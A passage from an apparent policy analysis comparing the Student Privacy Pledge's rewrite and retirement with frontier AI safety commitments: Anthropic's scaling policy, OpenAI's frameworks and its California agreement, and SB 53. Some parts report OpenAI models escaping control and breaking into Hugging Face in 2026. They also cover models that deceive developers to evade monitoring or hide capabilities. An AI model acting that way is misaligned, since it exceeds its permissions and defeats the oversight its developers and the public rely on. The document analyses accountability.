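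Companies had to sign the Pledge again when its text changed. The new text took effect on 1 December 2020 but bound each company only from the day it opted in, and the old text lapsed in June 2021, so a company could leave the Pledge by doing nothing. FPF had little choice but to require new signatures, because a deception claim needs a statement by the company, and a company that signed in 2015 had not agreed to the 2020 text.

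This probably explains why the number of signatories seems to fall and then rise. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) reported 436 in 2020. In August 2022, Law360's *Student Privacy Pledge Signee Scrapped After Data Breach* put the number at nearly 250, a drop of about 43%. In the Pledge's last months, FPF listed 498 on the Pledge's website. FPF has apparently never explained the difference.

The figure of 498 is probably a running total of every company that ever signed. When FPF retired the Pledge, it wrote that nearly 500 companies "have signed" since 2014, and a running total would have required only 62 new signatories after 2020. If 498 was the number of current signatories, the list doubled in under three years, after taking about five to grow from 200 to 436. But FPF used the same phrase about the 436, so that may be a running total too. Some of the missing companies could have merged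 or closed before the rewrite, and we can't tell how many read the new text and declined to sign it.

The largest companies don't seem to have dropped out. Law360 named Apple and Google among the signatories in August 2022, and a year later PowerSchool was advertising that it had signed the 2020 version.

FPF published a notice about each of the two companies it removed. It doesn't seem to have done so for companies that lapsed, although there were probably many more of them. A school that found a vendor on the list in 2020 would have had to check again in 2021 to learn that the vendor was no longer listed.

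### How the Pledge ended

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) retired the Pledge on 25 April 2025. In its notice, it cited the state laws passed since 2014 and a shift of attention towards data breaches, cybersecurity and AI, and concluded that the Pledge had "served its purpose". John Verdi, FPF's senior vice president for policy, told Mollenkamp (*Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, 2025) that the Pledge was not designed for the problems AI presents and that it made more sense to start afresh on those.

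FPF consulted the public for months before it rewrote the Pledge, but it doesn't seem to have consulted anyone publicly before ending it. The notice announced the retirement as already done. FPF promised to keep a public list of signatories until 31 July 2025, which gave schools 97 days to check it.

The notice also asked companies to remove "any internal or external content references" to the Pledge. GoGuardian, which sells software for monitoring students, told Mollenkamp that it would continue to meet the requirements and take the references off its website.

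FPF had a good reason to ask for this, because a parent who saw the logo in 2026 would wrongly think that the programme still existed. But it was also asking companies to delete much of the evidence that they had signed, while telling them in the same notice that they "remain legally bound" by the Pledge for data they collected as signatories.

### Proving a duty after the list has gone

The claim that the duty survives has some legal support. In 2004 the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers, and later applied a looser privacy policy to information it had already collected. The FTC treated both practices as unlawful. A former signatory that sold student records collected under the pledge would be doing something similar.

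To bring such a case, someone would have to show when the company signed, which version it signed, when it collected the record, and what it then did with it. The version matters because only the 2020 text exempts de-identified information. The collection date may be hard to establish if the company keeps a pupil's records from 2024 and 2026 in a single profile. A child who was in first grade when the Pledge ended will finish high school in 2036, so these facts could still matter eleven years after the public list was due to disappear.

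Some evidence will survive by accident. Web archives keep copies of old pages, and some school contracts contain the Pledge's text. FPF presumably has its own records, which a regulator could demand much more easily than a parent could. Companies also leave old announcements online. For example, PowerSchool (2023) described itself as a signatory of the "Student Privacy Pledge 2020" in a press release about another pledge.

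The two states that made most use of the Pledge both relied on companies' own posts about it. New York quoted Illuminate's blog post about signing, and Texas recorded PowerSchool's post three weeks after FPF's list was due to come down. In 2025, FPF asked signatories to remove every reference to the Pledge. If those companies had done so, the states would have had less to quote. The duty is therefore hardest to prove against the companies that followed FPF's request most carefully.

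FPF could have avoided this without misleading parents by asking each company to replace the logo with a dated statement, such as "We were a signatory from March 2016 to April 2025, and the Pledge still applies to student data we collected in that period," with a link to the text. It could also have left the list online with the dates each company joined and left, which would have taken very little effort.

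### The pledge FPF recommended instead

FPF suggested three replacements: the Student Data Privacy Consortium's standard contract, a compliance programme run by the company PRIVO, and the K-12 Education Technology Secure by Design Pledge. The last is a voluntary pledge from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect computer networks.

THE Journal's *CISA Launches Secure by Design Pledge with 6 Ed Tech Vendors* (2023) reproduces the text of the CISA pledge, which is much more precise than the Student Privacy Pledge. The CISA pledge has seven goals, each with a deadline three or six months after a White House summit on school cybersecurity in August 2023. Within three months, a company had to name a senior business leader responsible for security, publish a policy that lets outsiders test its products for flaws, and describe newly reported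 flaws completely. Within six months, it had to offer single sign-on and security logs at no extra charge, and publish security statistics and a "roadmap" for making its products safer. An outsider can check most of these from a company's website.

But the goals cover only security. A company could meet all seven and still sell students' data, build profiles of them and keep their records indefinitely. A signatory that moved from the Student Privacy Pledge to CISA's pledge would drop most of its privacy commitments. CISA's pledge also had far fewer signatories, with six at first (CISA, 2023) and eleven in a later CISA count.

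PowerSchool was one of the first six companies to join the CISA pledge. It announced this on 7 August 2023, almost 17 months before it discovered its data breach on 28 December 2024. K-12 Dive reported that the support portal the intruder used lacked multi-factor authentication. This didn't break the pledge, which asked companies to plan how they would encourage users to adopt multi-factor authentication but didn't require it on the companies' own support systems. FPF removed PowerSchool from its own pledge partly because the portal lacked this protection, and ten weeks later it recommended the CISA pledge.

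In its announcement, PowerSchool said it already met several of the goals, including free single sign-on and a policy for reporting flaws. It did not list the roadmap among them, so that goal probably required new work. The roadmap was due in February 2024, and it appears to be the plan that Texas says PowerSchool still hadn't published in 2025. The deadline made the alleged failure easy to see, but no one did much about it until a breach and a state lawsuit.

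### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations now include security strong enough to keep a foreign state from stealing model weights.

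Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold: its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial was still inconclusive. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the top level of security "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

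Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. If reaching a threshold would force a company to pause, the company has an incentive not to admit that it has reached it. The old policy had this weakness because Anthropic itself did the measuring.

Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a case to the US government for regulation. Instead of using the clause, Anthropic changed the policy, which did not require it to find that a competitor was about to pass a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the situation the company fears,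 in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

On the day the rewrite took effect, Holden Karnofsky, who led it, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He admits that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But he argues that rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can force a company to do the wrong thing. He also writes that he would have wanted a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable.

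Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because its earlier commitment to pause would at least have made doing so embarrassing.

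They still ended up mildly in favour. They thought Anthropic's options were to pause and fall behind, to keep the promise and use the escape clause, or to drop the promise openly, and that the last was best. They especially value the addition of risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, and of a public list of safety goals. Anthropic grades its own progress on those goals and calls them "not hard commitments".

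Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the security standard by then might have required a pause of years. Keeping the promise was therefore about to become much harder. Anthropic can say that it was honest to change the policy before that happened. A critic can answer that the promise never held Anthropic to anything difficult, because the company withdrew it just before it became hard to keep.

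The policy may have constrained Anthropic where compliance was less demanding. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is an insider with a stake in the answer, but he also doubts that the work deserved all the effort it got, which makes his account more believable. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to maintain those protections regardless of what competitors do.

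Anthropic published the new version on the day it took effect, without warning the public, though Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Its policy allows this. The board must approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date". The announcement doesn't contain the word "pause", so readers had to compare the versions, or find Karnofsky's post, to see clearly what Anthropic had removed.

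Anthropic lets readers compare versions of its policy by keeping every version since 2023 on a single page, with a dated note on each. Readers can see, for example, that in May 2025 it narrowed its promise about protecting model weights from its own employees, the same month the promise took effect. The page links to a marked-up comparison for that change and for several small ones in 2026, but not for version 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy might be unreadable, but readers could still follow a list of the commitments it dropped.

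### OpenAI's clause and the White House list

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

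The duty to tell the public is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can't easily check the others. But the clause covers only one kind of exit, and OpenAI can also rewrite the whole framework, as it had just done.

OpenAI published the new framework with a list of changes. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, could compare it with the 2023 version only because the old text was still public. He found that the list didn't mention that OpenAI had largely dropped its requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use.

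Nobody formally ended the White House commitments. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025, but the companies' promises were not part of that order. The commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, but the companies never specified whether a state law such as SB 53 would count. The text disappeared from the White House website with the rest of the Biden administration's pages, although the National Archives keeps a copy.

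In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed references to the commitments from its website. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. That reply is better evidence of a current promise than the 2023 announcement, but Anthropic might never have given it if nobody had noticed the deletion.

### Terms for leaving

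| Change | Warning to the public | Reasons given | Old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge rewritten, 2020 | More than a year, with public comment | Yes | Copies survive, including one held by a school board |
| White House commitments, 2025 | None, and no announcement | None | In the National Archives |
| Pledge retired, 2025 | Apparently none, but the list stayed up for 97 days | Yes | Commitments not set out in the retirement notice |
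| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | None | Yes | Public, with an incomplete list of changes |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | None | Yes, at length | Public, with every earlier version |

The companies and FPF mostly explained themselves well, but their explanations would have been more useful if they had come earlier and listed each promise that was ending. Williams and Freund list three options for Anthropic but omit a fourth, which was to publish the new policy as a draft so that customers, staff and governments could respond before the old promise ended. FPF had at least invited comments on the existing Pledge before it wrote a new one.

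A company should be able to strengthen a promise at once but have to wait, say, 90 days before weakening it. If a rewrite does both, the company can publish the two parts separately. Someone other than the company should keep the archive, including the dates each company joined and left, because a company that regrets a promise has little reason to preserve a record of it.

Leaving a pledge is less profitable if some of its duties continue afterward. Suppose that $1.5 million of the $2 million the reading-software company would gain by leaving comes from records it already holds. If the old promise still covers those records, the company gains only $500,000, which is still more than the $300,000 in contracts it would lose. But if 90 days' notice gives more districts time to switch and raises that loss to $600,000, the company does better by staying.

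This works well for student data because each record has a date. A promise to pause concerns models that don't exist yet, so there may be nothing for the old promise to cover. The nearest equivalent would be to require a company to apply its old policy to any model whose training began before it announced the change. The company could still change the policy for its next model, but it couldn't respond to a failed test by dropping a safeguard the week before the current model's release.

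Karnofsky's objection applies to all these terms. If leaving is harder, companies will promise less, and some may promise nothing. A short wait and a public archive should deter few companies that intend to keep their promises. A duty that continues after a company leaves is a greater burden, especially if a competitor is about to release something dangerous. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, handled that case reasonably. It allowed a company to go ahead if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

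## Promises made binding by contract and statute

A company can withdraw a public pledge on its own, but it normally needs the other party's consent to leave a contract early. It can escape a statute only by giving up the business the statute regulates. School districts have used contracts to turn promises like the Pledge's into legal duties, and state legislatures have imposed similar duties. California has since tried both methods on AI companies.

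### What a school district can put in a contract

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) wrote in 2020 that many schools held vendors to contracts that "are modeled after or heavily mirror the Pledge". If a vendor broke such a contract, a school could require the vendor to change its practices, cancel the contract, or sue. Unlike the FTC, the school doesn't have to prove that the vendor misled anyone, only that it broke the contract.

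Few districts have the lawyers to negotiate terms for every app, so the Student Data Privacy Consortium wrote a standard contract, the National Data Privacy Agreement, and released the first version in 2020. The vendor and the district attach a description of the product and a checklist of the data it will collect. The vendor agrees that the data still belongs to the district, that the vendor will not sell the data or use it for targeted advertising, and that the vendor's own contractors will accept terms at least as strict. The vendor must delete the data when the district asks and report a breach within 72 hours of confirming it.

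The contract also lets a district audit the vendor's privacy and security measures once a year or after a breach, a right the Pledge never gave. A vendor can sign a general offer at the back of the contract that extends the same terms to other districts in the state. Each district can accept by signing a single page.

The general offer can make a breach much more expensive for the vendor. Suppose a vendor charges a district with 20,000 pupils $4 per pupil, or $80,000 a year, and secretly sells their reading records. The district can sue, but contract damages normally cover only its own loss, perhaps $30,000 for staff time and letters to parents. The pupils' loss of privacy doesn't count, and parents usually can't sue on a contract they didn't sign. If the district cancels, the vendor loses another $80,000 a year. But if the vendor sold records from 100 districts of that size under the same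 terms, and they all cancel, it loses $8 million a year.

A district can replace a reading app fairly quickly, but replacing the system that holds its main student records is a large project. The right to cancel a contract is therefore weakest against companies like PowerSchool, which hold the most data.

Enforcing a contract also requires someone to notice the breach. In Utah, about half of the apps with a standard contract collected data that the contract didn't allow, and districts learned of it from an outside investigation. A contract can still be useful to a regulator years later. The FTC, for example, quoted Illuminate's contracts, in which the company promised to encrypt student data.

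### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI made a contract of a different kind in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, so he could have opposed the change. He agreed not to object in return for the promises in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main safety terms are:

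- When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings.
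- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

A San Francisco court will hear any dispute. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't cancel it alone, whereas Anthropic could drop its commitment to pause on the day it published a new policy. The clause on the committee is a little less secure, because it requires OpenAI to give advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority, which implies that some changes are possible.

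OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general sets no penalty for a breach. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, and the attorney general reserved all his other rights. But he gave up his strongest threat, opposing the restructuring, in exchange for the promises. Some of these are also loosely worded. Almost any measure would satisfy OpenAI's promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens", and the agreement does not define "safety and security issues".

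Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set similar conditions. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board after the first year. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not answer a request for details on how it would keep the nonprofit independent. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with a critic of the restructuring, described the two agreements more positively, as "additional hooks" for the attorneys general.

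Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour was court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. A committee that has delayed releases has more practical force than FPF's removal power, which it used twice in a decade.

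The group also found problems. It saw no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had its own staff. OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, with about a month left before the deadline. Outsiders didn't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had put its mission first when it let the tests continue. California sued over the break-in under consumer protection and nuisance law, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported, and not under the agreement.

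### California's student data law and its copies

Like a contract, the Pledge bound only the companies that signed it. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) binds every company that runs a service designed and marketed for schools and knows that schools are the service's main users. The governor signed it on 29 September 2014, and it has applied since January 2016.

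Under SOPIPA, a company may not use data from its service to target advertisements at pupils, build profiles of them except for school purposes, or sell their information. The company must also maintain reasonable security and delete data when a school asks. These duties are very close to the Pledge's. The statute sets no penalty of its own, so the state enforces it through the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

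The other bill the governor signed that week requires a California district's contract with a technology company to state, among other things, that pupils' records remain the district's property and what will happen to them when the contract ends. If required terms are missing and the company doesn't add them after a warning, the contract is void. This gives the company good reason to accept terms it might otherwise have resisted.

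By 2020, the Future of Privacy Forum had listed 19 other states with a version of SOPIPA. At least 40 states had student privacy laws of some kind by 2025, but that count overstates how many had bound companies, because it includes laws that regulate only schools and state agencies.

States have rarely enforced their student privacy laws. California and Connecticut first used their SOPIPA-type laws in the Illuminate case, and there is little sign of cases in the other 18 states that have one. Texas has such a law but relied on other statutes when it sued PowerSchool. New York, whose statute follows a different model, has settled with the College Board and Illuminate.

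SOPIPA removed the need to prove that a company had made a public promise, but it did not help anyone discover violations. Even the Illuminate cases began only after a data theft.

### Whether the Pledge prepared these laws or delayed them

The governor signed SOPIPA eight days before the Pledge appeared, so the Pledge could not have led to the law. If either influenced the other, SOPIPA probably influenced the Pledge. The bill was public while FPF and SIIA were drafting the Pledge, and in 2020 FPF borrowed a definition from the statute.

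The Pledge more plausibly influenced laws passed after SOPIPA. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote that the Pledge had influenced "lawmakers' approaches to regulating student privacy" and that laws like SOPIPA echoed its commitments. But a legislature that copied SOPIPA would have produced a law resembling the Pledge even if the Pledge had never existed. Stronger evidence of influence would be a committee report or a bill's author citing the Pledge.

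There is little evidence that the Pledge slowed the passage of state student privacy laws. States passed 24 in 2014, and FPF counted 130 passed between the Pledge's launch and 2020, or roughly 23 a year. They might have passed more without the Pledge, given the anger over inBloom.

Congress never passed the student privacy law that Obama proposed in 2015. Polis and Messer, who had convened the meeting that led to the Pledge, introduced their own bill that year, which also failed. Introducing it makes it less likely that they saw the Pledge as a substitute for a statute, though SIIA may have. Congress has passed so few privacy laws of any kind that the Pledge is hardly needed to explain why these proposals failed.

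With frontier AI, the voluntary promises came first. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The law made the practice compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found more widely that modest laws that match what companies already do have passed, while the strictest proposals have failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. The voluntary frameworks may have made a law easier to pass while also limiting what it demanded.

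### How SB 53 works

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform that many. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones.

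California law requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the use of outside assessors. The Legislature set no minimum standard for any of the ten, so the company chooses its own rules, which the law then requires it to follow.

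The company must review the framework every year and can change it at any time. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The text does not require the company to tell the public before it starts applying a weaker rule.

Each time a company covered by California's law releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which is useful to an investigator. For models it uses internally, the company must send risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see them.

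The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework. The state doesn't have to show that the statement affected anyone's decision to buy something, which avoids a difficulty California faces in its suit against OpenAI. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and the FTC's test for deception has no such exemption.

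A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The law counts four kinds of event:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage);
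- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's AI safety law sets high reporting thresholds. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone, and that the state said this did not meet the reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his stricter 2024 bill. OpenAI disclosed the break-in though it had no legal duty to. Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, the company had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators.

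OpenAI asked for a stronger law that August, with only days left in the legislative session. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the proposal, which would make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information.

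### Penalties and the lack of inspections

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty for a single violation is always less than a day's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is less than half an hour's revenue.

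Suppose a safeguard in the framework would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company $30 million. Even if the state were certain to act, a $1 million penalty would not make the company wait. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the state might count several, but it would need 30 at the maximum penalty to match that cost. The law can deter such a company only if a violation also damages its reputation or leads to other lawsuits.

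SB 53 also does little to help the state catch violations, because it requires no outside audit. A company must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, but it does not have to use them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a system that trusts companies to design their own practices and lets government verify their claims. SB 53 currently sets out the first part of that system in much more detail than the second. The report also concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

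Employees are the state's best source of information. If an employee who assesses or manages critical safety risks tells the attorney general that the company has broken the law, the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. These protections are strong but cover only staff responsible for safety risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

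The public can't yet judge how much information the state has received. Incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summaries are not due until January 2027.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not publish a separate framework for SB 53 until May, so the dispute was about the Preparedness Framework.

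The disputed clause concerns extra safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan reports two readings of when OpenAI must have them in place:

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex qualify? | Yes, by OpenAI's own classification | No, because OpenAI judged that it lacked long-range autonomy |
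| What a regulator must establish | Whether the safeguards were in place at release | Also whether the model could work independently for long periods |

OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That criticism is fair, because a company that interprets its own rule on release day knows which reading will let it release the model.

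OpenAI's reading also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex can work alone for long periods. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for this long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without seeing the evidence.

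SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, not a failure to comply with a framework. If a court accepted the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI would have failed to comply even if it had honestly misread the framework. Its public statement that it was "confident in our compliance" could still be lawful if the misreading was both honest and reasonable.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had apparently announced no action over the release. Other companies therefore don't know which reading California would accept. The office did say in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly.

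### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May for SB 53, sets out three risk tiers in each of three categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It treats a fourth, harmful manipulation, as exploratory. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts these as at least three violations. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

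This accusation is easier to check, since anyone can search the three safety reports for a tier. OpenAI could argue that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It had also assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, so the public did get a result for cybersecurity, although it was not called a tier.

The defence is weakest on loss of control. OpenAI writes in the governance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in that category, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its framework's assessments and their results. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no equivalent assessment. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should be able to point to the published result. If it did not, it would have to rely on the qualifier "where appropriate"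 to excuse it from assessing the risk that its own models had demonstrated in July.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports as the core of all three. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois House unanimously passed an audit requirement in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology news site. Audits would provide the routine check that California's law lacks.

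OpenAI now supports building on these laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law that would adopt the approach of all three states. A federal law could also weaken California's SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The European Union's AI Act has more demanding rules and much larger fines than California's law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. The code names four categories of risk that a company must assess, the same four that OpenAI uses in its governance framework, and generally calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models. The maximum fine for a provider of such models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion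 in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can collect for one violation.

### Whether the law rewards weak promises

If a state can punish a company only for breaking its own rules, the company has an incentive to write rules that are easy to keep. In its framework's section on outside assessors, a company could write "An independent evaluator will test every new model before release" or "We may ask independent evaluators for advice." SB 53 accepts either sentence because both describe the company's approach. With the first, the company risks a penalty of up to $1 million every time it skips a test, while with the second it can skip every test without breaking its framework.

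OpenAI's two documents fit this pattern. Not For Private Gain calls the governance framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists what is missing. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capability, and to work with third parties on evaluations. In the governance framework, it writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The governance framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, although the Hugging Face break-in involved models it was still testing.

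OpenAI openly distinguishes its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. It describes the new framework as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements", and OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a separate compliance document for SB 53, according to the news site TensorFeed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, and that policy contained the commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later.

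The public is worse off when a company puts its stronger promises in a voluntary document. OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it would update the document before any model reached a critical capability level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as critical in cybersecurity without making that update, and was working out safeguards as it went. OpenAI had at least announced in August that an update was coming, and it slowed training in the meantime. If the promise had been in the SB 53 framework, the state could have sued over it.

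The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards by which outsiders grade them. This describes SB 53 well, but the evidence that the law has weakened those standards is mixed. OpenAI's governance framework covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not separate risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added these subjects, which a government had chosen, because the European code required them. The governance framework is also only a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps for the European Union, where regulators may hold the company to stricter terms than those it has published.

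SB 53 also offers some protection against weakly worded frameworks. A company that writes "we may ask" must still disclose, for each new model, how far outside evaluators took part. If they took no part, customers and journalists can compare the company with its rivals. Eight Seoul signatories had no framework at all in March 2025. Having none is now illegal for a company that is large enough and under California's jurisdiction, and for such a company even a weak framework is an improvement.

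California's law may also apply to the voluntary documents. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could break the law by falsely claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework. The state could also argue that the Preparedness Framework is a "frontier AI framework", which the California Legislature defined as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI would answer that it has designated the other document as its framework, but the definition doesn't mention designation. The attorney general has not yet tested the point in court.

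## How far the comparison with student data holds

School software companies and frontier AI developers differ in how easily outsiders can enforce their promises and in how much the companies give up by keeping them. Some of these differences make AI promises easier to enforce or keep.

### Fewer companies and different customers

The Pledge's last public list had 498 companies, while about 20 have signed the Seoul commitments. A checking body with 60 full-time evaluators could assign three to each Seoul signatory, but each evaluator would have to cover about eight of the Pledge's companies. Large AI developers can also afford penalties. The FTC suspended Edmodo's $6 million penalty because the company couldn't pay it, whereas investors recently valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

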